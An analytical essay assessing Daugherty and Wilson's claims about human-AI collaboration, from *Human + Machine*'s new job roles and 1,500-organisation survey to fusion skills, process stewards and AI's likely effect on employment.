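Daugherty was Accenture's technology chief for many years. He studied computer engineering at the University of Michigan in the early 1980s, where a course with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter got him interested in AI. He later founded Accenture's AI business, which sold companies the kind of help his books said they needed. He retired in 2024 and became a part-time adviser. Accenture's web page *Human + Machine* (2020, since updated) lists him as senior technology advisor.

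According to the author note in their first book, *Human + Machine* (Daugherty and Wilson, 2018), Daugherty contributed his experience of helping organisations through changes in technology, and Wilson his expertise in research and technology strategy. The note doesn't say who wrote which chapters. In the acknowledgements, Daugherty and Wilson thank David Lavieri and Prashant Shukla for working with them every week on the research behind the book's main ideas, and Kate Greene for research throughout the project. Accenture holds the book's copyright.

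### Trainers, explainers and sustainers

In 2017 Wilson, Daugherty and Nicola Morini Bianzino wrote an article on the jobs AI will create. They accepted that AI would almost certainly displace more workers, but predicted that it would also create three kinds of new jobs.

Trainers teach AI systems how to behave. Robyn Ewing, for example, used to develop television scripts for Hollywood studios and then helped engineers create a personality for Sophie, a program that reminds people to take their medicine. Explainers tell managers without technical training how an algorithm works. Sustainers check that a system keeps operating as its designers intended.

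In the comments at MIT Sloan Management Review, Joseph Psotka complained that the article didn't estimate how many new jobs there would be. He guessed that 31 million jobs in transport, shops and services would disappear within 15 years, while the three new categories might provide a million. He was right that examples like Ewing's show that a job exists, but not how many people will have it. Another reader asked whether AI systems would become their own trainers and explainers. Developers now routinely use AI systems to train and test other AI systems, so the three categories may need fewer people than the article implied.

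MIT Sloan Management Review's *Revisiting the Jobs Artificial Intelligence Will Create* summarises a later conversation between the magazine's editor and the authors, who named four abilities that would become more valuable as people worked with machines: complex reasoning, creativity, social and emotional intelligence, and sensory perception. Including complex reasoning now looks like a mistake, because AI systems have become very good at it. A reader of the summary asked how explainers could do their job when even a system's engineers may not understand why it reached a decision.

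### The missing middle

*Human + Machine* made the three jobs part of a larger scheme, which runs from work that only people do, such as leading, empathising and judging, to work that only machines do, such as processing transactions and making predictions. Daugherty and Wilson call the area between them the missing middle, because "almost no one talks about it" and few companies were trying to fill it. It contains three roles in which people help machines and three in which machines help people.

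One of their main examples is Stitch Fix, which chooses clothes and mails them to its customers. A customer fills in a style survey and gives measurements. Software uses this information to narrow the stock to a manageable number of items, and a human stylist makes the final choice after considering the customer's notes and pictures. The software then learns from which items the customer keeps and which they return.

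The table applies all six roles to a company of this kind. The examples of training and amplifying come from the book's account of Stitch Fix, while the other four are hypothetical.

| Role | Meaning | Example at a clothing service |
|---|---|---|
| Train | People teach the AI system | Customers' returns correct its suggestions |
| Explain | People make its results clear to non-specialists | An analyst tells stylists why it left out a coat |
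| Sustain | People check that it works as intended | An auditor looks for customers it serves badly |
| Amplify | AI gives people better information | Software narrows the choice for the stylist |
| Interact | People use AI through speech or ordinary language | A stylist asks it for a winter wedding outfit |
| Embody | Robots share a workspace with people | A robot carries clothes to a packer |

Daugherty and Wilson's scheme helps managers notice tasks that people and machines could share. It is a weaker guide to employment, because a company can fill a role without hiring anyone. Stitch Fix's customers, for example, train its software by returning clothes. The software also varies what stylists see to push them out of habits, so it partly manages the people it assists. Daugherty and Wilson report that most of the 2,800 or more stylists were satisfied with the work, but their evidence comes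 from the company's internal surveys.

### The research on 1,500 organisations

Accenture said in its 2018 press release for the book, *“Human + Machine,” Management Playbook for Success in Age of Artificial Intelligence*, that Daugherty and Wilson had drawn on their experience and on "quantitative and qualitative research with 1,500 organizations". The 2017 article had described a study of large companies already using or testing AI, and Warwick Business School, reporting a talk by Wilson, called the 1,500 companies early adopters, so they were not a cross-section of business. Studying such a sample can reveal differences between adopters but not whether an ordinary company should adopt AI. The sample would also leave out any company that had abandoned AI before the survey.

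The size of the sample is also unclear. Daugherty and Wilson refer to more than 1,500 "practitioners" in the introduction to their book and more than 1,500 "companies" in a later chapter. The figure may combine the 1,090 companies and 450 case studies in their 2018 manifesto, which add up to 1,540. If so, about 30% of the "surveyed sample" consisted of case studies, which researchers normally choose because they are interesting.

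One of the book's main findings is that 9% of the sample were leaders who had already redesigned their work around people and AI. The authors attribute the leaders' success to five principles: a mindset open to redesign, experimentation, responsible leadership, good data and training in new skills. To support that explanation, they would need to show that the other 91% followed the principles less, and that the leaders weren't already richer or better run. According to a note, at least one estimate in the book comes partly from "Accenture client work", which outside readers cannot examine.

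The 2024 expanded edition covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request. NewSouth Books still cites research with 1,500 organisations in its description of that edition. Few companies used generative AI when Accenture did the original research, so the early results are poor evidence about it.

### Collaboration and automation

Wilson told his Warwick audience that companies using AI to work with people perform three times better than those using it to automate jobs. *Humans Are Underrated*, an interview with Wilson published by Salesforce, puts the advantage at more than three times, and often more than six, in areas such as speed, flexibility and decision-making.

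Both are second-hand accounts, and neither explains how Accenture sorted the companies into the two groups or who judged their performance. The meaning of "three times" is also unclear. If automation made a process 4% faster and redesign made it 12% faster, the improvement would be three times as large, but the redesigned process would be only about 8% faster than the automated one. Executives could rate speed from records, but "flexibility" has no obvious unit. The claim may be right about which group did better, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret without these definitions.

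In the Warwick talk, Wilson also forecast that companies that invested in collaboration between people and AI would increase their revenue by 38% and their workforce by 10% by 2022. The Accenture report *Reworking the Revolution* presents the 38% as an estimate for the following five years. That period has ended, so Accenture could now compare the estimate with what happened.

A third figure changed as Wilson repeated it. At Warwick, he said BMW had found that its teams of people and robots were 85% more productive than rigid automated assembly lines. In the Salesforce interview, he said "we found" the same 85% at BMW's plant in South Carolina, but compared the teams with people or robots working alone. *Human + Machine* makes this second comparison too, but credits researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and cites a 2014 magazine article. The finding therefore did not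 come from Accenture's study and cannot count as separate support for the threefold claim.

### Fusion skills

In 2022, Daugherty and Wilson published *Radically Human*, on how new technology is changing business. The last chapter of their earlier book, *Human + Machine*, had listed eight "fusion skills", their name for the skills people need to work well with AI. *Embracing Gen AI at Work* (Wilson and Daugherty, 2024) applies three of these skills to language models such as ChatGPT.

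*Intelligent interrogation* means giving a model instructions that improve its reasoning, for example by asking it to work through a budget step by step. *Judgment integration* means knowing when to check or overrule the model. A scientist who finds an error in a model's long calculation could ask a second model to redo that step, then give the corrected result to the first. *Reciprocal apprenticing* means teaching a model about one's business through examples and data while learning to use it better. A sales manager might supply past sales, then customers' budgets, then marketing reports, asking a harder question each time.

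The article relies mostly on other people's experiments, which makes it easier to check than the research on 1,500 organisations. But it sometimes omits the conditions of those experiments. It reports that one technique raised "the accuracy of AI's output from 16% to 99%" without naming the task. A reader could easily take this as a general result, but no technique could raise accuracy that much on tasks models already do well. Some of the advice has also aged quickly, because newer models reason in steps without being told to. The ability to recognise a wrong answer is as useful as before.

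Wilson and Daugherty surveyed 7,000 professionals and found that 94% were ready to learn the new skills, but only 5% said their employers were training staff on a significant scale. The 5% figure is more informative because it is easy to say one is ready to learn. Wilson and Daugherty advised readers to take courses themselves and named several providers, including Udacity, which they disclosed Accenture had recently bought.

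They also estimated that generative AI could augment, automate or reinvent more than 40% of US work activity. Their argument depends on the difference between augmenting and automating, but this figure combines the two.

### AI agents and process stewards

Wilson and Daugherty wrote about process redesign again in January 2025, after Daugherty had retired. A year later, Wilson wrote about it with Manish Sharma and Lan Guan. They describe three steps. A company first records how its work really happens. It then tests changes in a digital twin, a working computer model of a factory or process. Finally, it lets AI agents run the new process and adjust it.

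The mining company Boliden took the first step at its Aitik copper mine in Sweden, where it worked with the engineering firm ABB to copy the grinding plant's control system and connect the copy to a simulation. Building the simulation showed that Boliden's old model no longer matched the plant.

BMW's factories illustrate the second step. To check whether a new car would fit the production line, staff used to guide a real car body through it over several weekends, and in the paint shop they might have to drain and clean whole tanks. Simulation cut the process to three days. BMW also expects to save up to 30% of its planning costs. At Unilever's factory in Tinsukia, India, simulation increased the number of packaging trials from two to thirty a year.

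These company figures are the most solid evidence in the article, but they show the value of simulation and provide little evidence about AI agents. For the third step, Sharma and colleagues rely on Waymo's driverless cars and on their own economic analysis, in which they estimate that agents could fundamentally reinvent about a third of process tasks. Their survey of executives adds mostly opinion, such as the 87% who predicted a new era. The 20% who reported redesigning processes with AI "at the core" were describing their own companies, but each could decide what that phrase meant. Another 29% reported improving existing processes step by step.

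Waymo is an odd example for a co-author of *Human + Machine*. The company trained its system partly on more than 100,000 miles of driving by human experts, who served as trainers only until the system could drive without them. Daugherty and Wilson had conceded in 2018 that self-driving vehicles might replace some drivers, but they treated such cases as exceptions.

BMW's digital twin will include simulated workers, which the company will use to reduce physical strain, find the best procedure and decide how many people each job needs. Although simulated workers have no privacy to lose, Carr's comparison of sensor badges with Taylor's "one best way" also applies here, because real employees will have to follow the procedure.

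Sharma and colleagues criticise the "massive re-engineering projects" of the past, but they also want companies to redesign processes from scratch. They improve on Hammer's version by letting a company find its mistakes in a simulation before they disrupt real work.

### Experiments and employment

Two field experiments from outside Accenture tested what happens when people work with AI. In one, described by Fortune (2026), 244 consultants used the language model GPT-4 on a complex business problem. The researchers analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges and found that keeping a "human in the loop" took three very different forms, with different effects on performance and on the consultants' skills. This supports Wilson's view that companies need to design such work carefully. It also makes a single figure for the benefit of collaboration less useful, because the consultants used the same tool so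 differently on the same task.

The other experiment involved 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. According to a Fortune article (2025) by a fellow of the Harvard institute that led the study, working with AI was as good as working with a human teammate. An employer could respond by giving every employee an AI partner or by employing fewer people. The experiment supports the claim that AI can augment people, but it does not show that their jobs are safe. Neither study compared companies that had redesigned their work with companies that had only automated it.

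Most companies have not got far with redesign. In UK surveys that Accenture (2026) published in April, only about a quarter of employees said their team had restructured a major process around AI, and 46% of executives reported little effect from AI on profit and loss so far. The analyst firm Forrester reported in *Your AI Reinvention Needs An Engine* that only 13% of the 12,000 generative and agentic AI projects Accenture had run since 2023 had scaled. Some of these projects may be too recent to have grown, but redesign is evidently difficult even with Accenture's help.

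Wilson told the business writer Bernard Marr that progress is slow because most companies lack "the job designs to methodically connect humans and machines". That may be true, but it could explain away any failure, as could the claim in *What's the Big Idea?* that there are no bad management ideas.

According to Time, when *Human + Machine* appeared, Wilson and Daugherty expected the new jobs and other benefits to more than offset the losses, and thought retraining would be the main difficulty. Whether the jobs appear depends largely on sales. In Wilson's Warwick forecast, revenue grows by 38% and staff by 10%, so revenue per employee rises by about 25%. If sales didn't grow, a company with the same gain per employee would need about 20% fewer people. If a company grew by taking sales from competitors, they might cut jobs while it hired.

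A company can also shrink its workforce without laying anyone off, by hiring fewer people as its staff get more done. Wilson's studies of individual companies cannot show how such decisions add up across the economy.

In January 2026, Wilson and his co-authors wrote that AI agents, "far from rendering humans obsolete", elevate what people contribute. Experienced employees know things that nobody has written down, such as BMW workers' sense of how a BMW should look. As agents take over running a process, employees become "process stewards" who make sure it meets the company's ethical standards, legal duties and strategic aims.

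Someone will have to do that work, but Sharma and colleagues don't estimate how many stewards a company needs. Psotka made the same complaint about trainers, explainers and sustainers in 2017. If five stewards can oversee a process that once employed fifty people, those five may have better jobs, but the company will have to find other work for the remaining 45 or let them go.
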